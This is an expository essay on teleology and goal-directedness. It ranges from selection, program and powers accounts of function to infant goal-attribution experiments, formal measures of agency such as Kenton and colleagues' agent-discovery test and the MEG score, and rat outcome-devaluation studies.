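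Most people will find this hard to accept. Millikan observes that many writers on function, including Wright and Boorse, test definitions against ordinary usage. Her own definition was meant as a theory of what functions are, like the chemical theory of what water is, so an odd result in an imaginary case counts for less against it. This defence is reasonable for hearts but weaker for the walker, because whatever state moves the original walker's legs would move the double's legs in the same way, and we already had an explanation of the walk that mentioned only that state.

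Real traits can also gain uses they did not evolve for. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with their flippers, and Boorse thought digging was plainly one of the flippers' functions now, even if they did not evolve for it. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba called such new uses of old features "exaptations". They suggested that the enlarged feathers on birds' hands may first have helped catch insects, and that bones may first have stored minerals such as phosphate. A trait can also lose its use, as the whale's pelvis and the eyes of some fish that live in darkness may have done. If a trait's function depends on what it did for ancestors, these eyes would seem to still be for seeing.

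Someone who accepts a selection account can deal with many of these cases by considering recent generations instead of remote ones. If turtles that dug badly have lately left fewer young, digging helps to explain why turtles still have flippers like these. If sight has long been useless to a fish, seeing no longer helps to explain why its eyes are there. But earlier digging cannot explain what the first turtle to dig with its flippers did, because there was none. If that turtle was digging for the sake of its eggs, something about the turtle itself must have made this so.

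### A program in the bird

Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, thought that a program directs an animal's behaviour. He used the word "teleonomic", which the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had introduced in 1958 without defining it strictly. Some authors had applied it to any useful adaptation and others only to programmed activities. Mayr restricted it to a process or behaviour that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program".

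Mayr defined a program as coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. A program is material and exists before the process begins, so Mayr could say that the goal of such an activity "does not lie in the future, but is coded in the program". This answers all three charges in the same way as the thought of bread did. The program exists when the thrush sets out, and it stays the same whether or not the bird arrives. It resembles a design, but it does not require the thrush to have an idea of its destination or to have decided to go there.

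Some programs are closed, meaning that the animal's DNA contains the complete instructions. Others are open to experience. A gosling has an inborn program for following its parent, but it learns after hatching which object to follow.

Mayr contrasted programmed activities with processes such as the cooling of hot iron, which have an end point but no goal. Eve-Marie Engels objected that we can predict that a stone will fall when we let go of it, so by Mayr's standard it is programmed to fall. Mayr replied that a stone that kills somebody in the mountains would then have been programmed to kill. This is unfair to Engels, since the killing was not predictable in the way the fall was. Mayr's better reply is that all uranium decays according to the same law, whereas programs are highly specific and often unique.

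Mayr also denied that feedback is the essence of goal-directed behaviour. A thrush may use feedback to correct its course in a side wind, but that does not explain why it left. He thought the characteristic feature of such behaviour was whatever starts it.

It is less clear that the program contains the goal. Mayr wrote that a program includes a "blueprint of the goal", but he admitted that biologists inferred programs from behaviour and knew little about their molecular basis. A thrush could escape the winter by following an instruction to fly south when the days grow short, even though nothing in that instruction represents winter. The program would explain why the bird flies south, and the survival of earlier birds would explain why the flight has the purpose of escaping the winter.

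Mayr could accept much of this. He distinguished the causes at work in an animal from the evolutionary causes that explain why it has them, and he held that natural selection continually adjusts programs according to the value of the end points they reach. But he also wrote that the origin of a program is irrelevant to its definition. By his definition, an accidental double of a thrush would have a goal because it would have the same program. If that program specifies only the direction of travel and the length of the day, however, the double's goal would be to go south, not to escape the winter.

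### Whether survival is a purpose

Windelband knew Darwin's theory and did not think it solved the problem of purpose. In biology, he wrote, "purposive" describes only what enables an organism to preserve itself and its species, so it is not surprising that the fittest survive. In his view, people think they have learned more than this because "purposive" can also describe what realises an ideal or something else of value. He thought that natural processes often preserve structures that are useful for living but have no value in this sense.

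Explanations by natural selection are not empty, even if "the fittest survive" has little content. The claim that thrushes migrate because migration saved earlier thrushes from the winter would be false if the winters had been harmless, or if young thrushes had not inherited their parents' tendencies.

Windelband was right that survival is not the same as value. Selection explains the hooks that hold a tapeworm in its host's gut in the same way as it explains the heart, and we need not think it good that the worm stays there. But something can happen for the sake of an end that is not good, as when a burglar walks to a house in order to rob it. Windelband could answer that the burglar at least values the loot, whereas a tapeworm presumably values nothing. Selection does not remove this difference between a person's purpose and a hook's function, but the hooks' usefulness may still help explain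 why they are there.

Mayr's view was closer to Windelband's than one might expect. He thought adaptations are results after the fact and do not come from goal-seeking, so he considered "teleological" misleading when applied to hooks and hearts. He spoke of goals only where an activity had a program.

### Salt in a dry jar

Salt in a dry jar is soluble, even if it never touches water. Many philosophers take solubility to be a power, a real property the salt has now that is directed at dissolving. Others hold that a thing's properties are inert in themselves and that separate laws of nature determine what it does. Those who believe in powers reply that nothing could have the properties of salt without tending to dissolve.

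Tugby uses powers to explain goals because he thinks attempts to explain goals away have failed. Defenders of feedback accounts say that the dog shut in the cave would leave if the door opened. Tugby asks what makes this true. They cannot answer that the dog's goal does, because that would be circular, and if nothing does, its truth is a mystery. On his view, the dog has a power directed at getting out, and this power makes it true that the dog would leave in suitable circumstances.

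He takes the details from the philosopher Nick Kroll. To be disposed to do M in condition C is to be in a state directed at the end of doing M when C holds. If C comes about, either M happens at once or a process begins that would lead to M if nothing interrupted it. For example, salt dropped into water starts to dissolve, and it will finish unless somebody takes it out.

This approach also answers all three charges. The power exists now, it precedes whatever it produces, and it need never produce anything. Unlike an account based on ancestors, the approach applies easily to first instances, because newly made salt is as soluble as old salt. As with Aristotle's natural ends, the direction belongs to the thing itself.

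David Armstrong objected that if salt has a power directed at dissolving, then salt that never dissolves points to something that does not exist. Tugby answers that the salt is directed at dissolving as a type of event, not at a particular dissolving. Salt that stays dry then presents little difficulty, since plenty of other salt has dissolved. But if nothing soluble ever dissolved anywhere, followers of Aristotle would apparently have to say that salt was not soluble, because they hold that a type exists only if it has at least one instance. Tugby prefers Plato's view that types exist even without instances.

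Believing in such types is a large commitment to make just to explain solubility. The types are rather like the abstract ideal of health, which could not explain why a doctor's treatment began on one day and not another. But Tugby's types only have to determine what the salt's power is a power to do, since that power and the arrival of water explain when the dissolving begins.

A more common objection is that if powers are directed at ends, everything has a purpose, and an electron's charge would be directed at an end just as a thrush's flight is. Tugby accepts that every power is directed at an end, but he reserves the word "goal" for complex systems that are flexible and persistent, and is inclined to include systems that are only slightly flexible and persistent. A rolling marble has no goal because it does not correct its path when somebody knocks it aside.

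This reply avoids giving marbles goals by relying on flexibility and persistence, the two features that feedback accounts already used. If everything is directed at an end, directedness cannot distinguish a thrush from a marble. Directedness may also explain little, since a chemist can explain why salt dissolves by describing how water molecules pull its ions apart, without mentioning an end. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whom Tugby cites, complain that Kroll's notion of directedness is no easier to understand than that of a disposition.

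A system's powers also do not determine which outcome is its goal. In the earlier example, a heater was set to 20 degrees in a room with an open window, and the temperature settled at 14. The heater has the power to bring the room to 20 when the window is shut. With the window open, it also has the power to bring the room back to 14 after somebody has warmed or chilled it. Both powers are real, flexible and persistent. Tugby says that the goal is the outcome at which a system's characteristic powers are directed. But to decide that 20 is the characteristic outcome and 14 is not, we have to look at the heater's temperature setting or ask what the heater is for.

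People can also aim at the impossible. Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's example of Smith, who tries to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light. It is odd to credit Smith with a power to do what physics forbids. Tugby suggests that a type of event may exist even if the laws of nature rule out any instance of it, so that Smith's behaviour can still be directed at that type. He doubts that this would work for somebody trying to prove a false mathematical conjecture, and allows that such cases may need a separate account. One obvious candidate is an explanation by design, in which a mistaken idea of what can be proved guides the mathematician.

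### Parts that keep one another going

Living things, unlike salt or a heater, keep making the parts they depend on. A cell's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes help to make the material that renews the membrane. Enzymes also wear out, and the cell uses other enzymes to help replace them. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) use this kind of organisation to explain how living things can have ends of their own. They define the final cause of a part as its contribution to maintaining the organisation that makes the part possible. The membrane is for keeping the enzymes together, because a cell that lost its enzymes could not renew its membrane.

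Today's cell membrane holds together the enzymes that repair it tomorrow, so every cause comes before its effect, even though the membrane may appear to cause itself. López-Díaz and Gershenson emphasise that the parts of a living thing act, decay and need replacing at different rates. A diagram of the cell with arrows in a ring is therefore shorthand for a long series of events.

On this account, an earlier state of the whole explains why the parts are there, whereas Kant thought only a concept of the whole could explain this. A cell's membrane is there today because yesterday's cell, which already had a membrane, was able to build it.

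López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish living things from things that merely persist. A candle flame keeps going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does not make or mend the wick. A thermostat corrects the temperature, but people made its sensor and chose its setting, and it does not replace the sensor if it breaks. A virus depends on its host for much of the machinery it needs to continue, so López-Díaz and Gershenson do not count it as self-maintaining on its own.

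They describe goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance", the tendency of an organisation to preserve or restore the conditions it needs to survive. They reserve the word "agency" for organisms that also anticipate. For example, a thrush that fattens up before migrating is preparing for a hunger it does not yet feel, but the shortening days can trigger this. They write that such anticipation is "not a mysterious reversal of causality", because it relies on present states and traces of the past.

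All three charges therefore fail against this account as well. The organisation already exists, and it produces each repair before the repair can do any good. A cell that dies despite trying to mend a tear was still mending it for the sake of survival, because the machinery it used was there as a result of having helped keep the cell alive. In this respect, the account is much like a selection account with a shorter history. For example, an accidental double of a thrush would have no ancestors, but within hours its heart would have helped keep alive the body that maintains the heart.

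Critics such as DiFrisco and Gawne worry that "agency" may be an empty label for behaviour that biologists do not yet understand. López-Díaz and Gershenson respond by proposing experiments in which an investigator damages or removes a part that seems essential, then sees whether the organism restores it, replaces it or works around it. The claim that the organism maintains itself is weaker if the part turns out to be dispensable, or if the experimenter had been supplying it.

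They also propose, as a first step, some measures. One concerns the parts that connect an organism's signals with what it does. It weights each part by its importance for survival, and the score is the share of the total weight that belongs to working parts the organism maintains itself. Suppose a parasite has three such parts, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and its host maintains the one with a weight of 3. The score is then (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. The score depends on how the investigator chooses the parts and draws the organism's boundary, so a high score supports a claim about self-maintenance but cannot prove it.

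Living things seem to have ends other than staying alive. A Pacific salmon swims upstream to spawn and then dies, so the journey does nothing to maintain the salmon. If we say that it maintains the line of salmon instead, we are explaining the journey by what it did for earlier generations, as Wright and Millikan would.

An oak seedling needs both kinds of explanation. Its leaves make the sugar that feeds its roots, and its roots supply the water that its leaves need, so both are there to keep the seedling alive. This does not explain why the seedling grows into a tree, since it might survive for some time at a few inches tall. It grows because earlier oaks that grew tall reached the light and produced acorns. The seedling does not need an idea of a tree to grow towards becoming one, and it is growing that way now even if a deer eats it next week.

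## Attributing goals from behaviour alone

Nobody can ask a thrush or an oak seedling what its behaviour is for, as the neighbour could ask the walker, so observers have to infer its goal from what it does, what is around it and how things turn out. Babies have to understand other people largely in this way, because they cannot yet follow an explanation. Experiments suggest that they begin to expect goal-directed behaviour before their first birthday, and possibly before they attribute thoughts to anybody.

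### The jump over nothing

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which infants watched an animation of a small ball and a large one with a rectangle between them. The small ball approached the rectangle, stopped, went back, then jumped over it and came to rest against the large ball. The experimenters repeated the animation to let the infants get used to it, then showed two new ones without the rectangle. The small ball made the same jump in one and went straight to the large ball in the other.

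These 12-month-olds looked longer at the familiar jump, even though the straight path was new and infants usually look longer at what they have not seen before. A second group had first watched a version in which the rectangle stood behind the small ball, so the jump was never necessary. They showed no preference between the same two test films. The jump therefore seems to have surprised only the infants who had seen a reason for it, and is not simply more interesting to look at.

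*Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same pattern in nine-month-olds. Wik (2021) reports in *Teleological Stance*, a thesis reviewing this research, that six-month-olds did not show it. In a later version of the experiment, the small ball flew in over the rectangle, and infants could not tell whether it was moving by itself or somebody had thrown it. Nine- and 12-month-olds still looked longer at the needless curve. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) concluded that infants start from a principle about how actions go, not from features that distinguish people and animals from other things.

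Wik combined the results of 15 papers on 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. Across 36 experimental conditions, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a small effect. In 17 control conditions, looking times did not differ reliably.

### An action, an outcome and an obstacle

Gergely and colleagues at first took their result to mean that one-year-olds treat the ball as a rational agent with intentions. Critics objected that expecting a path is not the same as attributing an intention. Two of the experimenters, Csibra and Gergely (1998), then proposed more modestly in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* that infants relate an action, an end state and the physical obstacles without supposing that the ball thinks or wants anything. They treat the end state as the goal only if the action is the most sensible way to reach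 it in the circumstances. Csibra calls this way of interpreting events the teleological stance.

If infants relate these three things, they should be able to infer any one from the other two. The original experiment tested whether they could predict a new action once the obstacle was gone. In another, a screen hid the place the ball jumped over. When the experimenters removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer at the jump if nothing was there, as though they had assumed an obstacle.

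A third experiment did not show the goal. A large ball followed a small one. When the small ball slipped through a narrow gap between two barriers, the large ball went round them, and it was still in pursuit when it went out of view. The experimenters then widened the gap. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the large ball still took the detour than when it went through. They also looked longer at an ending in which the small ball stopped and the large one went past it. They had apparently worked out that the large ball was trying to catch the small one, although they had never seen it do so. Nine-month-olds did not show this pattern, or the one in the experiment with the screen.

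Csibra and Gergely illustrate their proposal with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by an outcome that comes after it, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state that comes before. They believe that infants begin with explanations of the first kind, which are "neither mentalistic nor causal", and later learn to attribute to the agent a desire for the goal and a belief about the obstacle.

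If this is right, children begin with something like the teleology of the end and move on to the teleology of the design. But this sequence does not support Windelband's claim about causes. The infant's expectation is produced by its own present idea of the large ball, not by the other ball's future arrival there. Infants, like adults, can use a future outcome to predict an action whether or not that outcome causes anything.

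Csibra and Gergely also explain why children would need to go beyond the teleological stance and attribute beliefs. When someone acts on a false belief, the real situation does not explain the action. If a child knew that a shop was shut but could not yet attribute beliefs, someone's walk there would seem pointless. Attributing beliefs also gives the child a new way to influence people. Nobody can alter a future state directly, so a child with only the teleological stance could stop the walker only by getting in the way, whereas a child who understands beliefs could say that the shop is shut.

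Younger infants also seem to have trouble with failed actions. In an experiment by Brandone and Wellman that Wik describes, infants watched a person reach over a barrier for a ball. When the barrier was later removed and the person made the same arching reach, infants of 10 and 12 months looked longer, whether or not the person had grasped the ball earlier. Eight-month-olds looked longer only if the person had grasped it. The younger infants may have tied the goal to an outcome they could see, though a failed reach may also be harder to follow.

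These findings do not rule out that infants attribute thoughts, and Csibra and Gergely admit that infants could be crediting the ball with a desire. They suggested testing autistic children, who often have difficulty with tasks that require attributing beliefs, and predicted that these children would have no trouble with the jumping ball. That result would be evidence that attributing goals and attributing beliefs are separate abilities, at least in those children.

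### Other explanations of the looking times

The simplest rival explanation is that infants look longer at whatever is visually new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Infants looked 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. They also looked 1.7 seconds longer at expected events that were visually new than at the last showing of the film they had become used to. If visual novelty caused both differences, the same factors should have affected both, but they did not. Infants who had become more thoroughly used to that film reacted more to visual novelty but not to unexpected events, while age affected only the reaction to unexpected events.

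This is good evidence against the rival explanation, but the collection includes experiments about physical objects, such as a ball that hovers in mid-air, so it does not concern goals alone. Journals may also have favoured positive results, in which case the true effect could be smaller than the published averages. One of Kunin and colleagues' statistical tests found signs of this bias and another did not, and Wik found signs of it too. The two analyses also disagree about age. Kunin and colleagues found a weaker reaction to unexpected events in older infants, whereas Wik's results suggest that the ability develops late in the first year.

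Another view is that infants learn about goals by reaching for things themselves. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) raises two difficulties for this view. Infants would first have to understand their own goals, and it is not obvious how they could learn this from sensations of light, sound and movement. They also seem to understand actions they have never performed, such as jumping over a barrier. A human appearance may help infants attribute goals, since in one study infants of six and a half months expected efficient movement from a person and a humanoid robot but not from a box. But Csibra later found that infants of the same age did expect it from a box that had gone round the obstacle sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other.

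Some of the evidence comes from measures other than looking time. Csibra describes an experiment by Gergely and others in which 14-month-olds saw a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most of the infants later used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket round her shoulders with both hands. They could have copied her movement equally well in both cases, so the difference suggests that they had considered why she used her head. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* (Gredebäck and Melinder, 2011) reports that four-month-olds' pupils widened when they saw someone feed another person in an irrational way, but only when the scene supplied plenty of context.

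The basic finding has held up in recent work. In a control experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, 24 infants aged 12 months looked longer at a figure that took a needless detour to an object than at one that went straight there. The Bayes factor was about 324, meaning the data were that many times more probable if infants look longer at inefficient actions than if they do not. Mascaro and Csibra, in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*, found that 14-month-olds looked longer even when two partners each acted efficiently but wasted effort as a pair.

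Such confirmation is useful because not every well-known result about infants has held up. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), a replication by many laboratories, produced evidence against the claim that infants prefer a figure who helps another up a hill. Infants could still recognise goals without having this preference, though.

### Goals as what best predicts behaviour

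Infants may attribute goals because doing so helps them predict what will happen. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the test of whether something has a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes the three levels at which he thought we can study a system. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physical parts, or we can take the "design stance" and predict that it will ring at seven because that is what alarm clocks are for. We usually take the "intentional stance" towards people, treating them as rational agents and working out what they would do given their beliefs and desires.

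The neighbour who knows that the walker wants bread can predict the route, the stop at the counter and perhaps a visit to another shop if the first is shut. Predicting all this from the walker's muscles and nerves would be hopeless in practice. But saying that a rock rolling downhill wants to reach the bottom adds nothing to what we can predict from its shape and the slope. For Dennett, a system has a goal to the extent that attributing the goal helps us predict its behaviour in this way. By that test, the ball in the animation had the goal of reaching the other ball only while that goal predicted its path, and it no longer counted as having one once it jumped with no obstacle in its way.

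The view deals well with failure, since the wish for bread predicts the walk to the shut shop. It also implies that the walker's accidental double has a goal as soon as it sets out, because ancestry makes no difference to prediction. Its weakness is that the usefulness of attributing goals seems to depend on who is predicting. Someone who could calculate the motion of every particle in the walker's body would have no use for goals, but the walker would surely still be going for bread. A defender can answer that this person would miss a real pattern, since many physically different walks all lead to bread.

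Dennett's test also cannot always settle which of two reasons was the real one, a question Davidson thought had an answer. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that on a causal view a reason is part of what produces the action, whereas on Dennett's it is the best explanation someone could give. If getting bread and escaping the guest predicted the walk equally well in every circumstance, Dennett would have no ground for calling one of them the real reason.

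### Movement towards a target

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an optimising system without referring to a predictor. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. He calls the range of starting points the basin of attraction.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It makes a guess, x, and measures the error as (x² − 2)². It then changes the guess slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

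x' = x − 0.004x(x² − 2).

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and after many steps the program settles at about 1.414. If somebody changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses return to about 1.414. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin. This is too broad, because from −1 the program goes to −1.414.

A team of builders with a blueprint is also an optimising system, because they will rebuild a wall if somebody knocks it down overnight. A satellite is not, since it does not return to its old orbit after a push. A ball in a valley is only a weak optimising system, because a fence would stop it, while a robot whose task was to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the fence.

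Flint's definition is close to the older accounts of flexible and persistent behaviour, and it has similar trouble with failure. On the morning when the shop was shut, conditions were outside the basin of attraction, so we can't use the definition to work out the goal of that walk.

Flint treats a tree as an optimising system in which we cannot separate the part that optimises from the part being optimised. He also asks how easily we could give a system a new target. Changing a few items in a robot's memory may be enough to make it move a vase to another place. No comparably small change would make a ball roll somewhere else, and to change the shape of a tree's leaves we would have to alter the genes in all its cells. A system as easy to redirect as the robot probably contains something like a thermostat's setting, but we find that out by changing its insides, not by watching it.

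### What would happen if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. It explains this with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water as well as a plug would, but it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

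In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It ends up on the side it chooses with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose that the ice changes, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four. The figures are reversed, and a mouse that wants cheese should choose left in order to end up on the right. If it learns about the change and switches, it is an agent by this definition. If it goes on choosing right, then getting the cheese was perhaps only a lucky result of a fixed tendency.

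The walker passes this test even on the morning when the shop was shut, because they would have stayed at home if they had learned that the walk would not lead to bread. A thermostat fails it, because if it is wired to a cooling unit, it still switches the unit on when the room is cold. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They treat many programs trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, in the same way, because the training process adapts to what actions lead to, while the finished program usually does not. This resembles the selection accounts, in which the purpose of a thrush's flight comes from earlier thrushes.

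Kenton and colleagues note that their definition fits well with Scott Garrabrant and others' description of agents as "ways for the future to influence the past". In their diagrams, an arrow runs from what happens after the mouse's choice back to the rule by which it chooses. This arrow represents the influence of a general fact, such as how slippery the ice is, which the mouse may learn from earlier trials. The full version of the description adds that the influence goes through the agent's model of the future. Such a model is a present state, so the description is much closer to the teleology of the design than it sounds.

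### Measuring how well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It compares how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal with how well we can predict them by assuming that it chooses at random:

MEG = max E[Σ (log q(D | I) − log(1/n))].

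Here D is a choice, I is the information available when the system makes it, and n is the number of options. The goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. The symbol q is the predicted probability of each choice if the system is pursuing that goal. Each possible level of success has its own prediction, which is as random as it can be while still achieving that level. "Max" means we use the level that predicts best. E is the average over the choices the system actually makes, and Σ adds up the results if there are several choices in a row.

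Suppose that a mouse turns left or right at a fork, that cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and that the mouse can tell which. It turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives this turn a probability of 0.9. The logarithm of 0.9 is −0.105 and that of 0.1 is −2.303, so the average is

0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325.

A random guess gives each turn a probability of 0.5, whose natural logarithm is −0.693. The score is the difference, −0.325 − (−0.693), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A mouse that turned at random would score 0, and one that always turned towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. For a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.19, the figure MacDermott and colleagues report.

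Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, and a system scores 0 for any goal that its choices cannot affect. A mouse that turned *away* from the cheese 90 per cent of the time would also score 0.37, since knowing where the cheese is helps just as much in predicting which way the mouse will turn. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, though they say that one could give such cases a negative score.

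They also tested the measure in a small simulated world in which a program had to reach a square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards 0 as they made the program's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the program still moved perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. A high score is therefore strong evidence of a goal, but a low score does not rule one out.

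Used this way, the measure improves on just saying that a goal "explains" some behaviour. But the score depends on which situations we include. If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always turns left scores 0.69 for getting cheese. If we start putting the cheese on the right half the time and the mouse still always turns left, its score falls to 0, even though the mouse has not changed.

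The measure also distinguishes poorly between means and ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a choice affects a later result only through an intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the result. If the walk can lead to bread only by getting the walker to the counter, the walker must score at least as high for some goal about being at the counter as for any goal about having bread, even though nobody would conclude that the walker mainly wanted to be at the counter.

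### Whether the observer chooses the goal

Two 2025 papers dispute whether any such measure can reveal a goal that a system has independently of the observer. Abel and colleagues argue that we can call something an agent only relative to our own choices about where the system ends, when it counts as the source of its actions, which of its possible goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. In their most troublesome examples, we can describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Any behaviour is also consistent with valuing nothing, because every action is then equally good.

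Abel and colleagues are right that no measure works without such choices, and Kenton and colleagues agree that their own method depends on which variables we put into the model. But this doesn't make the choices arbitrary. A car's speed also depends on the frame of reference, yet everyone who measures it relative to the road should get the same speed. Some choices are also better than others. The walker's wish for bread helps us predict what the walker will do next, whereas the rock's supposed goal doesn't help us predict what the rock will do. Abel and colleagues would reply that preferring useful predictions is itself a choice, which is true, but we make that choice everywhere in science.

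Rajcic and Søgaard criticise MacDermott and colleagues' measure more directly. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Every route leads to the same amount of cheese, so a mouse that wanders about cannot be distinguished from one that is looking for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, since every behaviour is equally directed at the missing cheese. But "permissive" seems the wrong word, because every behaviour scores 0, which is no evidence of a goal. The example shows that the measure is too strict, since even a mouse that searched every corner for cheese would score 0, just as the cat at the empty mousehole had no goal on some of the feedback accounts.

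They also ask how specifically we should describe a goal. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and the mouse may want this cheese, any cheese or just something to eat. The crouching cat raised the same problem for the feedback accounts. Another objection is that the measure treats everything except one chooser as a fixed background. When two mice race for the same cheese, each has to allow for what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

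Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score measures only how well a model fits a system. The first claim seems too strong, since whether a given goal predicts the mouse's turns better than chance does not depend on anybody's opinion. The second seems about right, since predictive success shows how well the goal fits the turns but not what produced them.

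### An end reached and an end represented

Suppose a lamp always shines on the side of the fork where the cheese is. One mouse has learned that the lamp means cheese, and goes that way to get some. Another has only acquired a tendency to turn towards light. If each turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, both score 0.37, because the formula depends only on the choices, the information available and the value of the outcomes. Anything else about the mice can affect the score only by changing what they choose.

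We could try to separate them by moving the lamp to the wrong side or spoiling the cheese. Experimenters use such tests to distinguish a habit from an action that depends on its expected result. But we can't derive these tests from the score alone, and their results would be another record of choices. In principle, a long enough list of instructions such as "in this situation, turn left" could reproduce any finite record without containing anything that stands for cheese. When an animal copes with many new situations, it becomes hard to believe that it is following such a list. We then have a reason to think the animal represents its goal, but that reason depends on our beliefs about brains as well as on the behaviour.

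Kenton and colleagues' test goes further than a record of choices because it covers what a system would do if its actions had different effects, and it can exclude the rock and the broken thermostat. It still does not require an idea of the result, because a system might adapt by dropping whatever has stopped working and repeating whatever works, as feedback and selection do. MacDermott and colleagues themselves suggest that looking inside a system could have advantages over relying on its behaviour.

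The animated ball is an extreme case. In the first film the infants saw, the small ball always ended up beside the large one, and its jump suited the obstacle. An observer who judged it by that film alone would have had good evidence of a goal. But the ball was a picture on a screen and had no idea of where it was going. Only the experimenters who made it, and perhaps the infants by the end, had such an idea.

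## Testing whether a representation of the goal is at work

One of our two mice goes to the lit side of the fork to get cheese, and the other just turns towards light. They should stop behaving alike if the experimenter puts them both off cheese. The experimenter has to do this away from the fork, for example by making both mice ill after they eat cheese in their home cages, and then keep cheese out of the maze. Otherwise even the mouse that just turns towards light might find cheese at the end of the passage, dislike it and learn to avoid the passage. If a mouse stops going to the lit side before it has any new experience of what is there, it must have brought some information about the cheese with it.

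Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) that changing an outcome's value should directly affect an action only if the animal knows that the action produces the outcome and can judge the outcome by its present needs. The walker's design had the same two parts, a belief that walking to the shop leads to bread and a desire for bread.

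### Rats that no longer wanted the food

Adams and Dickinson published the first successful experiment of this kind in 1981. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some of the rats then ate pellets and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several repetitions, these rats ate fewer pellets than rats whose illness had not been paired with eating them. They also pressed the lever less than the other rats did in a test where it delivered nothing.

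Nelson (2006) reports in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* that during training the rats earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each, for a total of about 500 presses.

No rat received a pellet during the test, so a future pellet cannot explain why one group pressed more than the other. Past rewards cannot explain it either, because both groups had been rewarded equally for pressing. The illness had followed eating rather than pressing, so it had not punished the movement itself. The rats must have had some present state that stood for the pellets and connected them with the lever.

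The test can miss such a state. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, thirsty rats became ill once, straight after earning sucrose solution. They kept pressing the lever as much as other rats unless they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. Balleine and colleagues then trained 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight became ill immediately after a session with sucrose, and the other eight six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the drink. The next day, the first group performed the action closer to the reward less often than the second, but performed the earlier action just as often.

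The rats were like a walker who has gone off bread but still sets out for the shop and hesitates only at the counter. In a further experiment, they performed the earlier action less after tasting the sucrose again. They may therefore have had an idea of the sucrose all along, but an out-of-date idea of how good it was. This is not settled, since the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats could adjust without a second taste.

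### What longer training does

In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500, at one press per pellet. Illness then put some rats in each group off the pellets. When tested with a lever that delivered no pellets, the averse rats with less training pressed less than healthy rats with the same training, but those with more training pressed about as much as healthy ones. The rats with more training pressed less once the lever delivered pellets again, which showed that they had acquired the aversion but that it had not affected their pressing until then.

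Psychologists call a rat's lever press a habit when the sight of the lever triggers it, whether or not the rat still wants the food pellets. A selection account still fits such a press, because it happens as a result of earlier presses bringing food. But no idea of food directs it, even though it may look exactly like a press by a rat that wants a pellet.

*Stimulus control of habits* shows how well adapted a habit can be. Rats had learned to press one lever in response to one signal and a second lever in response to another. They chose the correct lever whether or not illness had put them off the food, and their aversion reduced their pressing only when food was available again. An observer who scored their choices would have found a strong tendency to do what gets food.

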